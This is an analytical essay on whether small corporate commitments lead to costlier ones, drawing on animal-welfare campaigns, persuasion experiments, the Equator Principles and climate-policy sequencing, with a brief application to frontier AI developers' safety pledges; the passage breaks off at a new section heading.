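# From cheap commitments to costly constraints: sequencing demands in corporate campaigns, from animal welfare to AI developers

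## The question, and how to judge a case

A corporate campaign is an organised effort, usually by people outside a company's management, to make the company change a practice. It puts pressure on the company directly rather than through legislatures or shoppers. Trade unions developed the method, which the research group Animal Ask, in *Corporate Campaigns*, dates to the American textile workers' fight with the manufacturer J.P. Stevens between 1976 and 1980. Environmental, fair-trade and animal-welfare groups have used it since. Much of its appeal is that one company can buy far more than one shopper. Fortune (2015) reported that the average American would eat about 258 eggs that year, while the catering company Aramark would buy 230 million.

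Campaigners call the specific change they demand an "ask", and their first ask is often smaller than the change they most want. A group that wants a company to give up something profitable may first ask for a statement, a published report or a deadline some years away, hoping that a company that agrees once will agree again. Campaigners and researchers have long disagreed about whether this works. The disagreement now matters to people who want the companies building the most capable AI models to accept limits on what they build.

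### How a campaign applies pressure

Most campaigns start in private. The Humane League, an American animal-welfare group, described its routine to Animal Charity Evaluators (2014), an organisation that assesses charities in that field. Its staff first tell a company that it has fallen behind on some practice and that they would rather settle the matter quietly. If the company refuses, they launch a petition and a website, often with a video, and send these to the company's managers and staff. They then go to journalists, retailers and investors, and sometimes hand out leaflets at the company's doors. The Humane Society of the United States relied more on persuasion. It bought shares in nearly every listed food company so that it could keep pressing executives who did not want to talk. It dealt with about 100 companies at a time and ran only four larger campaigns in ten years.

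Much of a public campaign's effect comes from the threat of it. Most companies sign without a public campaign, according to the EA Forum's *Corporate animal welfare campaigns*, perhaps because they want to avoid the publicity.

An outside group cannot strike, so it threatens the company's reputation. Animal Ask calls this extortion, and *Corporate Campaigns* argues that a company concerned only with money should make any concession that costs it no more than the campaign would. Studies of share prices after bad publicity give a rough idea of the campaign's cost. The significant short-run falls ranged from 0.82%, after anti-sweatshop campaigns, to 5.67%, after reports of pollution, though some studies found no clear effect. A loss of 1 to 5% across an American grocery sector worth $750 billion would be between $7.5 billion and $37.5 billion, more than the $6 billion that one estimate gave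 for moving the country's hens out of cages.

That comparison makes the campaigners look stronger than they are, because researchers tend to study the scandals that made the news, and the calculation is based on a campaign that hits every grocer at once. Still, the model explains part of the bargaining. If executives think only of money, they will grant an ask that costs less than the scandal and refuse one that costs more, however good the case for it.

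A company that gives in to a campaign usually publishes a pledge with a deadline. Under pressure from Greenpeace, for example, Coca-Cola announced that it would stop using HFCs, a family of climate-warming gases, in refrigeration by the 2004 Athens Olympics (Stanford Social Innovation Review, 2003). A pledge to buy only cage-free eggs by a given year has the same form. *Tactics In Practice*, a 2026 review by Faunalytics, a research group that serves animal advocates, says that advocacy groups check such pledges by reading the company's reports, asking its suppliers or looking at outside audits. The deadlines deserve some suspicion because many companies, Faunalytics notes, choose them under pressure from campaigners or to match other companies, without realistically estimating how long the change will take.

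### Cheap commitments and costly constraints

Suppose the people who live above a restaurant want quiet at night. They could ask the owner to put up a sign about respecting the neighbours, to post noise readings in the window, or to promise that the terrace will close at ten o'clock starting three summers from now. Each of these is a cheap commitment because agreeing to it costs the owner little at the time. Closing the terrace at ten this Friday is a costly constraint because the owner loses some of the highest-earning hours of the week.

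The promise about three summers from now is hard to judge because the owner has to give up something only when keeping it. Many corporate pledges are like this, so nobody can judge them by counting signatures before the deadlines pass.

The policies of frontier AI developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, also combine cheap and costly promises. There are few such developers because building a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026). A Californian law requires those with annual revenue above $500 million to publish a safety framework if they train models using more than 10²⁶ computing operations, according to the law firm Mayer Brown (2025). The framework sets out which dangerous capabilities the developer tests for and what safeguards each requires. METR's *Common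 Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) counted twelve companies with frameworks in December 2025. Publishing a framework is cheap. Eight of the twelve also described conditions for halting a model's development, which would be costly to honour, and by July 2026 four of those eight had weakened or voided pledges to pause unilaterally, according to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026).

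### Momentum or lock-in

Does winning a cheap commitment from a company help or hurt a campaign's next demand? The Sentience Institute, a research group that studies social movements, has collected animal advocates' arguments on each side under the names "momentum" and "complacency".

People who expect momentum think a first win changes the company, because somebody there now has the job of carrying out the pledge, suppliers have begun to invest, and the campaigners know whom to call. Josh Balk of the Humane Society told Animal Charity Evaluators that other issues are easier to raise once a relationship exists, and gave the example of the caterer Compass Group, which had adopted policies on eggs, crates for breeding pigs and eating less meat. Balk also thought the first company in a sector was the hardest to win, because its competitors then struggle to hold out. Coefficient Giving, a funder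 of such campaigns, argues that campaigners made backsliding less likely by making animal welfare a concern for company boards. Campaigners also learn to negotiate and gain morale, as Animal Charity Evaluators' 2025 review *Better for Animals* points out, and separate organisations get used to working towards one goal. Someone who believes all this will plan an escalation ladder, a sequence of asks in which each costs the company more than the one before.

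The opposite prediction, lock-in, is that winning a weak standard makes a stronger one less likely. A company that has earned good press with a cheap change has less to gain from an expensive one, and its executives can point to the old pledge when campaigners return. Members of the public who hear about a reform may decide that the problem is solved. Campaigners can tire, or spend years defending a standard that was never worth much. The Sentience Institute adds that companies might use their new contacts with campaign groups to weaken the groups' opposition, especially where money changes hands. Animal Charity Evaluators expects campaigns to work less well once the public and the press tire of repeated appeals.

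Companies can also cause lock-in on purpose, through pre-emption. *Self‐Regulation and the Market for Activism* (Baron, 2016) sets out an economic model in which firms regulate themselves before anyone targets them, to forestall or soften a campaign. The voluntary standard need only be high enough to send the campaigners elsewhere, so it may fall well short of what they wanted.

Both accounts can be true of the same company. A pledge might give it the staff and suppliers that make a harder demand easier to grant, but it might also make refusal easier, since a good name cushions a firm in a scandal. Or it might make refusal harder, since *Corporate Campaigns* counts a company that proclaims a value and visibly fails to uphold it among the easier targets. An early win helps if it makes agreeing easier by more than it makes refusing easier. The Sentience Institute reported that a clear majority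 of researchers in its field expected momentum to outweigh complacency. It also warned that people who had worked on welfare reforms might lean that way out of optimism, so the majority view is weak evidence.

### Four tests

Anyone who wants to know which prediction a particular case supports has to answer four questions.

1. Did the same companies accept the harder ask?
2. Did they carry it out?
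3. Did the industry's standard rise?
4. Did the later result follow from the first win, or from something else?

The smaller and larger concessions should come from the same company, because momentum and lock-in are both mainly claims about what happens to a firm after its first concession. If one supermarket publishes a report and a different one changes its suppliers five years later, the movement has won twice, but neither supermarket has moved from a smaller concession to a larger one.

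A movement can win ever stronger pledges without changing what companies do. Companies sometimes adopt a policy on paper and carry on as before, which scholars of organisations call decoupling. The usual check is the fulfilment rate, the share of pledges past their deadline that companies have carried out, but this rate depends on what companies choose to disclose. Animal Charity Evaluators warned in 2014 that firms may stop publishing updates after announcing a pledge, and that outsiders can find it hard to verify the updates they do publish.

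An industry's standard depends on what its least willing firms do. A few admired companies can keep improving while the rest of the industry ignores them, and the total effect may then be small. In other cases, the first signers resist the harder demand, but a legislature or a few large buyers impose it on everyone. Someone who looked only at the original signers would call that a failure.

### Why order in time does not prove cause

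Whether the first win caused the later one is the hardest of the four questions, because the obvious evidence is misleading. Even if a cheap pledge had no effect, the companies that signed it could still be much more likely than others to accept a costly one some years later, which would look like momentum.

In a hypothetical industry of 100 companies, 30 are willing and 70 are reluctant. Willing companies accept the cheap ask 90% of the time and the costly ask 60% of the time, while reluctant companies accept them 20% and 5% of the time. Accepting the cheap ask has no effect on the later decision. On average, 41 companies accept the cheap ask (27 willing and 14 reluctant), and about 17 of those, or 41%, go on to accept the costly one. Of the 59 that don't accept the cheap ask, between four and five, or 8%, accept the costly one. Companies that accept the cheap ask are therefore about five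 times as likely to accept the costly one, but only because a larger share of them were willing to begin with.

This is selection, and there are good reasons to expect it in real campaigns. *Corporate Campaigns* observes that some executives already agree with the campaigners and change course before anyone threatens them. Campaigners also look for firms that are likely to yield; in Baron's model, activists expect to gain more from vulnerable targets than from tough ones. Some companies would have changed anyway. Animal Charity Evaluators guessed that outreach generally brings a policy forward by one to ten years, but admitted that it had no direct evidence for the figure.

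Selection can just as easily be mistaken for lock-in. Once the large, brand-conscious companies have signed, campaigners are left with smaller firms and firms that care less about their image, a difficulty that Animal Charity Evaluators describes. The campaigners' success rate then falls. An observer might blame a complacent public or a weak first standard, when the remaining companies would have refused in any year.

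A common cause can also make an early win appear to have led to a later one. A movement that is gaining money, staff and public sympathy may be strong enough to win a cheap demand one year and a costly one five years later, even if the first win didn't help. New laws and falling prices can have the same effect. Faunalytics raises this problem about its own graphs of fulfilled egg pledges: companies that appeared to be keeping their pledges may have been obeying the law, since the European Union banned the barest cages from 2012 and ten American states have banned cages or restricted the sale of eggs from caged hens.

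Researchers have tried to work around this problem. In 2018 Founders Pledge, which advises donors, compared the dates of egg campaigns with the dates of pledges. It found that many large companies had signed just after campaigners targeted them, that a number had announced the change jointly with an advocacy group, and that companies made no new pledges in periods without campaigns. Faunalytics considers this evidence persuasive but not proof, and would like a shared database of which companies campaigners targeted, when, and how. Even if fully accepted, the Founders Pledge evidence shows only that campaigns produce pledges and doesn't address whether one pledge produces the next.

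The best evidence on whether a cheap pledge helps or hinders a later costly one would come from similar companies, some asked for the cheap pledge first and others for the costly one straight away. Such comparisons are probably scarce, because campaign groups choose their targets in order to win. Without them, one can look at how the first pledge affected the company's response to the second demand. If staff, auditors or supply contracts arranged for the cheap pledge later served the costly one, that would favour momentum. If executives cited the old pledge when they turned the new one down, that would favour lock-in, though executives who never meant to agree might say the same. And if companies that never signed anything changed at the same time and by the same amount, a law, a price or a shift in public opinion probably caused all the changes.

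## Small requests before large ones: the experiments, and the banks that adopted the Equator Principles

Campaigners can seldom choose at random which companies hear a small request first, but psychologists can do this with people. Jonathan Freedman and Scott Fraser did so in Palo Alto, California, and reported in 1966 that people who had first heard a small request were more likely to grant a large one later. Psychologists call this the foot-in-the-door effect, and at first sight it supports the escalation ladder.

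### Two experiments in Palo Alto

For the first experiment, the researchers telephoned 156 housewives picked at random from the directory. The caller, who said he was from a consumer group, asked some of the women to answer a few questions about household soaps, and put the questions to those who agreed. He asked others the same thing but told those who agreed that he was only lining up respondents. He told a third set about the group and its survey but made no request. Three days later the researchers called all of them again, and some new women for the first time, and asked for something much larger. They wanted to send five or six men into the house for two hours to count and classify its household products.

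| Earlier contact | Agreed to the visit |
|---|---|
| Request to answer questions, which the caller then asked | 52.8% |
| Request to answer questions, which the caller never asked | 33.3% |
| Description of the survey only | 27.8% |
| None | 22% |

These percentages count every woman the researchers approached, including the third or so who refused the soap questions, as Macmillan Learning's *The safe-driving sign study* points out. Counting everyone protects the result from selection bias. About four in five of the women who answered the questions later granted the large request, while none of those who refused did. That gap would exaggerate the effect of the questions, because the women chose which group they were in. The fair comparison is 52.8% with 22%, which is still a big difference.

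Agreeing without doing anything had a much weaker effect. The gap between 33.3% and 22% is about four women in a group of forty, and could easily be due to chance. Perhaps a pledge does little to make a company more likely to agree to the next request until the company has begun to carry it out, though one small experiment on housewives is weak evidence for this.

In the second experiment, researchers went door to door asking people either to sign a petition or to display a three-inch sign, in support of either safe driving or keeping California beautiful. Two weeks later, different researchers, who did not know what each household had been asked, requested permission to put a huge, badly lettered safe-driving sign in the front yard for seven to ten days. Of the people first asked to display the small safe-driving sign, 76% agreed, compared with 47% of those asked for one of the other three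 combinations of topic and task, and under 20% of those not visited before. A small request on one subject therefore helped with a large request on another, but it helped most when the subject and the task were the same.

### A small and unreliable effect

Later researchers never obtained an effect as large. Beaman and colleagues (1983), in *Fifteen Years of Foot-in-the-Door Research*, found no effect or a reversed one in nearly half of the usable studies. Dillard, Hunter and Burgoon (1984), in *Sequential-Request Persuasive Strategies*, found that even under the best conditions, the average correlation between hearing a small request first and granting the large one was .17. If half of a study's participants agreed to the large request, that correlation would mean about 58% agreeing after a small request and 42% without one. Such a difference would be useful to a campaign dealing with hundreds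 of companies, but it is too small to predict what any one of them will do.

The original household-products experiment has also replicated poorly abroad. Gamian-Wilk and Dolinski repeated it in Poland and Ukraine for *The Foot-in-the-Door Phenomenon 40 and 50 Years Later*. In 2003 the small request worked in Ukraine but not in Poland, and in 2013 it had no significant effect in either country. These results may reflect attitudes to letting strange men into one's house more than the effect of small requests in general, and Macmillan Learning suggests that testing the same idea with a more plausible favour would be more informative.

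The usual explanation is self-perception. According to this theory, people learn what they are like partly from what they do, so someone who has signed a petition may conclude that she is a helpful person. Burger and Caldwell (2003), in *The Effects of Monetary Incentives and Labeling on the Foot-in-the-Door Effect*, tested this by paying some people a dollar to sign a petition about homelessness. The paid signers were less likely than the unpaid ones to see themselves as altruistic, and two days later they were less willing to help with a food drive. Dillard and colleagues also found that an incentive attached to the first request affected the outcome, but they did not find that a more demanding first favour had a stronger effect, which the theory also predicts. They judged the theory seriously flawed.

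Burger had argued earlier, in *The Foot-in-the-Door Compliance Procedure* (1999), that a first request sets off several processes at once, some of which make people more likely to agree to a second request and others less likely. Someone may feel more helpful after doing a first favour but also resent being pestered. This would explain why the published results conflict, and it makes the result of any particular sequence hard to predict.

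A company that signs a pledge to stop a campaign's bad publicity has an obvious outside reason for signing, as did the petitioners who were paid a dollar. If small requests work through self-perception, a pledge won by threat should help less with the next demand than one the company gave freely.

### Consistency, and the failed replication of 2024

Consistency is the other common explanation. People who act against their beliefs feel an unpleasant tension, called cognitive dissonance, which they can relieve by changing those beliefs. An executive who has defended a pledge in public might come to believe in it for this reason.

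In the standard laboratory test, students write an essay for a position they oppose. Researchers remind some students that they are free to refuse, and simply instruct the others to write it. Those who feel free to refuse cannot blame the experimenter for what they wrote, so according to the theory they should change their minds more. Croyle and Cooper found this in a 1983 experiment with an essay in favour of banning alcohol on campus. The difference was very large, at 2.4 standard deviations, but each group had only ten students.

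Vaidis, Sleegers and colleagues (2024), in *A Multilab Replication of the Induced-Compliance Paradigm of Cognitive Dissonance*, ran a version of that experiment with 4,898 participants in 39 laboratories across 19 countries. Reminding participants that they could refuse made no significant difference to how much their attitudes changed. Whether or not they were reminded, people who wrote against their own view moved towards the position they had argued for more than people who wrote on a neutral subject.

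Critics objected that the people who were supposed to feel they had little choice rated their freedom, on average, at the middle of the scale, perhaps because modern consent forms stress that taking part is voluntary. Both groups might therefore have felt dissonance, in which case comparing them would show nothing. Other critics reanalysed the data and found that essay-writers who felt freer had changed their minds more.

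Sleegers, van Leeuwen and colleagues (2024), in *When Replication Fails*, answered that nine earlier studies had reported even higher feelings of choice in the low-choice group and had still counted as support for the theory. People with strong opinions may also both resent the essay and refuse to change their minds, which could explain the link between feeling free and changing one's mind. Sleegers and colleagues accepted that one failed test does not refute dissonance theory. But their survey of the earlier experiments is at least as damaging as the replication, because most had 10 to 25 people per group and none had registered its plan in advance.

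The critics may be right about the choice reminder, but the claim that people reliably bring their beliefs into line with their public actions is now too uncertain to base a campaign plan on. The replication doesn't rule out a simpler possibility, that people who have to argue for a position partly persuade themselves of it.

### When a good deed excuses a bad one

A first good deed might also make the next one less likely. Moral licensing is the tendency of people who have just done something good to allow themselves a lapse. It would be a form of lock-in for individuals. *A Meta-Analytic Review of Moral Licensing* (Blanken, van de Ven and Zeelenberg, 2015) combined 91 studies and found a modest average effect of 0.31 standard deviations.

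The effect may be smaller than that. Blanken and colleagues had already tried three times to repeat experiments in which people who wrote about their own good traits became less generous or less cooperative. All three attempts failed, including the last, which had 940 participants. Kuper and Bott (2019), in *Has the Evidence for Moral Licensing Been Inflated by Publication Bias?*, then adjusted the average for journals' preference for positive results. One method cut it to 0.18 and another to roughly zero. Licensing is therefore a weak reason to expect a company to backslide after a first pledge. But licensing concerns only the behavior of whoever did the good deed, so these results leave open whether onlookers then demand less.

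### Asking for too much first

Campaigners could also start with a large demand that they expect a company to refuse, then make a smaller one. Robert Cialdini and colleagues tested this approach in 1975 by asking students at Arizona State University to take a group of young delinquents to the zoo for two hours. Students agreed far more often if they had first turned down a request to volunteer regularly at a juvenile detention centre for two years. Psychologists call this the door-in-the-face technique. Cialdini thought it worked because the asker appears to have made a concession, and the other person feels obliged to make one in return.

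This experiment has held up better than the household-products one. In an article for the Society for Personality and Social Psychology, researchers in Cologne described putting the same requests to 410 people on a university campus and getting almost the same pattern. Genschow, Westfal and colleagues (2021) also reported, in *Does social psychology persist over half a century?*, that hearing another small request first did not produce the same result. That counts against the idea that people agree simply because they were asked twice.

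The average effect of starting with a large request is also small. Dillard and colleagues put it at .15, close to their figure for starting with a small one. People seem readier to agree to a request than to carry it out, so a campaign that counted only signatures would overrate the technique. *The Door-in-the-Face Persuasive Message Strategy* (Feeley, Anker and Aloe, 2012) found a correlation of .126 with agreeing and a statistically insignificant .052 with following through. The *50-Year review of the Door-in-the-Face message strategy* (2025), which drew on more studies, found correlations of .14 and .08, both significant.

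These averages are too close to show which order is better, but Dillard and colleagues found that opening with a large request worked only if the smaller one followed quickly. Delay made no difference to the foot-in-the-door effect. A campaign group might therefore open a single negotiation by asking for more than it expects to get. If it returns two years after a refusal with a milder request, the company's executives will probably not feel that they owe it a concession. The evidence for starting small doesn't cover gaps of years either, since those in Palo Alto were three days and two weeks.

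### What carries over to a company

In the Palo Alto experiments, the same person heard both requests. At a bank, the head of public relations might sign a pledge, and a lending committee that has never met her might decide on the harder demand four years later. The committee's members won't remember feeling helpful, and they may feel no discomfort about breaking another department's promise. The favours in the experiments were also worth little to anyone, while a bank that declines to finance a dam loses the fees.

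Employees can still feel embarrassed or proud, and some of them make decisions. Unlike a person answering the telephone, a company also has written policies, staff whose job is to apply them, and critics who keep copies of its promises. If a small first commitment binds a company, it probably does so through these. A study of banks that lend for dams, mines and power plants examined whether this happens.

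### The Equator Principles

In the early 2000s several environmental groups targeted ABN AMRO, Barclays, Citigroup and WestLB. The Rainforest Action Network campaigned against fossil-fuel and logging projects that Citigroup had financed, and Friends of the Earth attacked ABN AMRO and other Dutch banks over palm oil in Indonesia. In 2002 a coalition of such groups published its demands of the financial sector in the Collevecchio Declaration. The four banks and six others responded in June 2003 with a voluntary standard of their own, the Equator Principles. Banks that adopt it commit to assessing and managing the social and environmental risks of the large projects they finance.

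The Equator Principles spread fast. From 2006 they nominally covered about 80% of cross-border project lending, and by September 2011 they had 70 adopters. Joining was easy, and campaigners complained that a bank could become a member by issuing a press release.

Haack, Schoeneborn and Wickert (2012), in *Talking the Talk, Moral Entrapment, Creeping Commitment?*, studied what happened to the banks after they adopted the Equator Principles. They held 42 interviews with bankers, campaigners, consultants and others, and sorted statements in more than 750 public documents from 2003 to 2010 by type of narrative. In the early years the banks mostly talked about how many had joined and why it made business sense, while campaigners called the principles a fig leaf. From 2007 the banks talked more about carrying out the principles, describing internal policies, training and public reports. Some promised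 to apply the principles to other kinds of lending. Campaigners had been criticising the banks on these subjects.

Haack and colleagues call the first part of this process moral entrapment. A bank under criticism repeats its critics' language and professes their values, and then has to live up to its own words or look like a hypocrite. They think "creeping commitment" follows, in which the bank gradually starts doing what it had at first only said it would do. This can happen without anyone at the bank deciding to become greener, because critics can check each promise and the bank makes another when it answers them.

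In 2004 the campaigners founded BankTrack, a network of 36 groups, to monitor project lending from outside the banks. Inside the banks, the employees responsible for applying the principles also checked compliance. One of them described carrying the campaigners' demands into the bank, and a campaigner said that frustrated bank staff needed the outside groups to help them overcome resistance from colleagues. The same employee recalled that bankers had dismissed greater openness about their lending as impossible but accepted it some years later. Several banks said they had stayed out because they feared that the principles "may get out of control", which suggests that they expected signing to have real consequences.

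This is a better basis for expecting momentum than the foot-in-the-door experiments, because it identifies people with a reason to keep pushing after the first pledge. Haack and colleagues also expect bankers to change their convictions to escape dissonance, but the 2024 replication gives some reason to doubt that they would. Creeping commitment could still occur without that change, since a sustainability officer who wants a bigger budget and a campaigner with a record of old promises can both keep pressing bankers who remain unconvinced.

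### Or did the banks only change what they said?

The rival explanation is decoupling, in which an organisation formally adopts a policy but doesn't change its practice to match. The sociologists John Meyer and Brian Rowan argued in 1977 that organisations decouple when outside expectations interfere with their work, and that the arrangement could last. King and Lenox (2000), in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, found something like it in the American chemical industry. Firms that had joined Responsible Care, a voluntary environmental programme, improved no faster than firms that had not.

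Some of what the bankers told Haack and colleagues fits this account. One said that banks restructured loans as general corporate lending, to which the principles did not apply. A consultant described new risk grades that kept projects out of the strictest category. One banker had met people from another bank who were surprised to hear that it needed to train its project lenders about the environment. A campaigner said the usual pattern was some years of resistance, followed by a watered-down version of the original demand, such as a working group.

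Haack and colleagues think decoupling is a passing stage, but they acknowledge that they have no direct evidence of how closely any bank's lending matched its policy, or of whether the match improved. Most of their documents record talk, and much of the later talk was about what the banks intended to do. They also cannot tell whether the criticism caused the change in the banks' language. They argue that low entry requirements helped the standard to spread, that stricter ones might have confined it to a few banks, and that it may be worth tolerating some hypocrisy for a while. That is good advice only if the banks' lending later changed, which the study could not establish.

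Even the creation of a sustainability department fits both accounts. The department could give the campaigners' allies inside the bank more influence, or it could handle complaints so that the bank's lenders can keep lending as before. It would help to know whether the department can stop a loan, and whether it ever has.

A bank's loan book would be more informative than its statements. A bank that financed ten dams a year before signing might then finance six under the principles and the other four through ordinary corporate loans. It could still truthfully claim full compliance in its annual report. If the bank's commitment is gradually growing, it should bring dams like those four under the principles over the following years or start turning some of them down. If it has decoupled its policy from its lending, the number outside the principles will stay at four or grow, even if its reports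 improve.

Following similar banks that never signed would also help, because the early adopters were mostly in Western Europe and North America, where banks faced strong pressure over their reputations and might have tightened their lending anyway. If a bank's standards slipped as soon as BankTrack turned its attention elsewhere, pressure from critics had maintained them and the bank's own commitment had added little.

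## Does a modest concession weaken the demand for more?

If a bank keeps improving only while its critics watch it, it will stop improving if its first concession leads them to stop watching. The experiments on small requests were about the person who grants the favour, but campaigners also need donors, voters and officials to keep wanting more after a company makes a concession.

### Conceding enough to prevent a campaign

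Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett (2000), in *Self-Regulation and Social Welfare*, modelled a polluting industry and a public that wants a law against the pollution. Fighting for the law takes time and money, and the public may lose. If the industry voluntarily cleans up a little, the law would bring a smaller improvement and may no longer be worth fighting for. The industry can therefore head off a campaign for the law by making the public better off.

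The model predicts that firms clean up more when the threat of a law is greater. Maxwell and colleagues measured the threat by membership of conservation groups and found that higher membership led firms to release less toxic waste. Innes and Sam (2008) similarly found that firms in states with more environmentalists were more likely to join 33/50, a voluntary American programme for reducing toxic releases.

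Both findings suggest that firms clean up when they feel threatened, but neither shows that the clean-up reduced anyone's support for a law. Innes and Sam list other motives for volunteering, such as avoiding boycotts, liability or frequent inspections. One motive is the reverse of pre-emption. A firm that has already cleaned up may want a stricter law because the law would cost its competitors more.

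### A worked example

A simplified illustration, much cruder than the model of Maxwell and colleagues, helps to show where momentum and lock-in disagree. Suppose a campaign group presses for a strong standard only if

p × (V(strong) − V(current)) > c

where p is the group's chance of winning, V is the value it places on a standard, and c is the cost of the campaign.

Suppose the strong standard is worth 100, the current one is worth nothing, the group has a one-in-five chance of winning, and the campaign costs 15. The expected gain is 0.2 × 100 = 20, which is more than 15, so the group campaigns. If the company first volunteers a step worth 25, the expected gain falls to 0.2 × 75 = 15, which no longer exceeds the cost, so the group does not campaign.

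But the voluntary step might make the company easier to beat, perhaps by proving that the change is practical. If the group's chance of winning rises to 0.3, its expected gain is 0.3 × 75 = 22.5, so it keeps campaigning. The company would then have to concede 50 instead of 25 to stop it.

People who expect lock-in think the concession mainly shrinks the gap between the current standard and the strong one, while people who expect momentum think it mainly raises the chance of winning. In the example, the gap shrinks by a quarter, so the chance has to rise by a third, to about 0.27, for the group's expected gain to return to its original level. The cost can also change, since a first win may bring a group more staff and donors.

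On these numbers, the campaigners gain from pre-emption. Before the company acted, the campaign was worth 20 − 15 = 5 to the group on average. The voluntary step gives the group 25 for certain and saves it the cost of a campaign. Maxwell and colleagues also describe conditions under which self-regulation leaves both sides better off.

The group does lose if it overrates the step. If the step is worth 5 but the group believes it is worth 25, it stops and ends up with 5. Had it known the true value, it would have campaigned, with an expected result of 5 + (0.2 × 95) − 15 = 9. Pre-emption can also be bad for the people or animals who suffer the harm, if the strong standard matters more to them than to the group deciding whether to campaign.

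Who gains from self-regulation may also depend on whether the government is an active regulator. *Private Politics and Public Regulation* (2017), a later model by Georgy Egorov and Bård Harstad, covers boycotts as well as laws. In this model, when there is no active regulator, firms regulate themselves to prevent or end a boycott, which helps activists at the firms' expense. When there is one, firms regulate themselves to avoid a law, and they benefit instead of the activists. The option to self-regulate also causes delay.

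### Voluntary programmes and support for a law

Malhotra, Monin and Tomz (2018), in *Does Private Regulation Preempt Public Regulation?*, tested whether a voluntary step reduces the demand for a stricter one. They ran experiments on voters, government officials and activists reached with help from the conservation group Audubon. All three groups were less inclined to seek tougher regulation after learning that firms had adopted a fairly modest environmental programme. This is stronger evidence for lock-in than a survey of the public would be, because one might expect activists and officials to be harder to satisfy than voters.

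The effect was strongest when every company in the industry had joined. This is a problem for campaigners, who usually count full coverage as a success. When only a few leading firms have signed a pledge, campaigners can point to the firms that refused as an obvious reason for a law, but they lose that argument once the whole industry has signed, even if the pledge is weak.

### Saving electricity in Japan

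People may also be satisfied by their own efforts. After the Fukushima nuclear accident in 2011, Japan shut down most of its reactors, and a campaign called *setsuden* ("power saving") encouraged households to turn down their air conditioners and unplug appliances. About four years later, Seth Werfel surveyed some 12,000 people in Japan. He gave half of them a checklist to record how they had saved energy, and asked everyone whether they would support a higher tax on carbon emissions. People who received the checklist were about 13% less likely to support the tax (Kubota 2017, *Emphasizing individual solutions to big issues can reduce support for government efforts*).

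The checklist only reminded people of what they had already done to save electricity. Werfel's explanation, in *Household behaviour crowds out support for climate change policy* (2017), is that this made them think the country had made enough progress. He later sent the checklist to about 200 people who had not received it the first time, and those who ticked the most boxes turned against the tax the most. This fits his explanation, but people chose how many boxes to tick, so those who ticked more may have differed from the others in other ways.

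A checklist with one very easy action had no significant effect. Yet people who ticked a box to say that recycling was important were 15% less likely to support the tax, and the drop was largest among those who said they cared most about the environment. If companies' statements of principle affect the public in the same way, asking for such statements, the least demanding request a campaign can make, could do some harm. Werfel also tested whether feeling morally good explained the loss of support, as moral licensing would predict, and got no clear answer.

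Landcare Research's *Crowding out* reports a similar result from New Zealand, where researchers surveyed 1,846 owners of small rural properties. Those who first read about the importance of individual action on climate change were less supportive of climate policy for farming.

*Moderating spillover*, by contrast, reports that thinking about one's own green behaviour rarely reduces support for climate policy and sometimes increases it. It reduced support only when people read that individuals, not industry, would bear the policy's costs. A demand on a company makes industry pay first, so Werfel's result may not apply well to corporate campaigns unless the company persuades its customers that the costs will be passed on to them.

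### A nudge and a carbon tax

The most detailed evidence comes from six experiments that researchers at Carnegie Mellon and Fordham universities published in 2019. They asked people to imagine being policymakers and decide whether to adopt a carbon tax of $40 a ton. Some could also adopt a "nudge", a measure that steers people's choices without restricting them. The nudge would have electricity companies sign customers up for renewable power unless they opted out. In some experiments everyone considered both policies, and the researchers varied the order.

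| Tax on offer | Would adopt the tax when offered alone or first | Would adopt the tax when a nudge was also on offer or came first |
|---|---|---|
| Carbon tax | 70% | 55% |
| Carbon tax, with its costs stressed | 45% | 26% |
| Carbon tax, with its costs stressed and an unrelated nudge on pensions | 44% | 44% |
| Carbon tax, order varied | 61% | 43% |
| Higher social security tax, with a nudge on pensions, order varied | 59% | 41% |
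| Carbon tax, order varied, alumni of a public policy school | 76% | 59% |

The pensions nudge had no effect on support for the carbon tax, so people weren't simply reluctant to pass two policies at once. Support fell among the alumni even though more than half of them had worked on public policy. But when the researchers repeated the first experiment with 800 people, support fell by only about eight points, which was not statistically significant.

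Most participants thought the nudge would cut emissions at least as much as the tax, although the tax would cut them far more. In the terms of the worked example, they overvalued the current standard. Even those who rated the tax as more effective became less willing to adopt it once the nudge was available, perhaps because they wanted to avoid paying.

In the fourth row of the table, people who decided on the tax first were more likely to adopt it than people who decided on the nudge first. They were also about as likely to adopt the nudge (87% compared with 84%), so asking for the tax first did not reduce support for the nudge. Campaigners who use an escalation ladder assume the opposite. But the participants gave up nothing by ticking a box for a tax, while a company will often refuse a costly first demand.

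The last experiment, with 757 people, tested ways to reduce the effect. Support for the tax was 70% when the tax came first and 60% when the nudge came first, but the difference fell just short of statistical significance. Support for the tax rose to 72% when the researchers added that the nudge would make only a small difference to emissions, and to 73% when they said instead that the government could use the revenue to cut other taxes. Neither message significantly changed support for the nudge.

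Campaigners could copy the first message by saying, on the day they win a cheap commitment, how little it will achieve. Raimi (2021), in *How to encourage pro-environmental behaviors without crowding out public support*, gives the related advice to present small actions as steps towards a larger goal. But the company signed partly to earn praise, and if a campaign group belittles the pledge at the joint press conference, the next company has less reason to sign.

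### Starting with the cheap measures on purpose

Many climate policy specialists nevertheless recommend starting with cheap and popular measures. Economists have long considered a carbon price the least expensive way to cut emissions, but California and the European Union promoted clean technology first. In *Policy sequencing toward decarbonization*, Meckling, Sterner and Wagner (2017) argue that this order made later policies easier to pass because it created businesses that wanted them and lowered the cost of clean energy.

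California shows how the new businesses can help. The state began requiring utilities to buy renewable power in 2002 and passed a broad climate law in 2006. When opponents tried to suspend that law by referendum in 2010, clean-technology investors helped pay for the campaign that defeated them. The political scientist Nina Kelsey calls this process a "green spiral". Legal Planet's *Step-by-Step* (2024) explains that a growing clean-energy industry gives political support to stricter climate policy, which makes the industry grow further.

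Germany's solar policy shows how an early measure can reduce the cost of a later one. From 2000, the country guaranteed a high price to anyone who sold solar power to the grid, and the resulting demand helped manufacturers make panels far more cheaply. Cheaper solar power makes limiting coal less expensive for everyone.

Michael Pahle and colleagues argued in 2018 that early policies can build the institutions that later ones need. The European Union's carbon market, for instance, began in 2005 with a three-year trial in which governments gave companies nearly all their permits for free. The trial put little pressure on companies to cut emissions, but it set up the system for measuring those emissions.

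In the worked example, all of these changes would raise the chance of winning the strong standard, but it is hard to show that they did. Peng (2026), in *Policy Sequencing Towards Long-Term, Deep Decarbonization*, cites data showing that the largest emitters introduced incentives before carbon prices. But a country whose voters worry about the climate would probably adopt both policies, starting with the easier one, even if the first did not help bring about the second. Montfort (2023) noted a lack of systematic evidence on whether sequencing increases public support.

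### The American test

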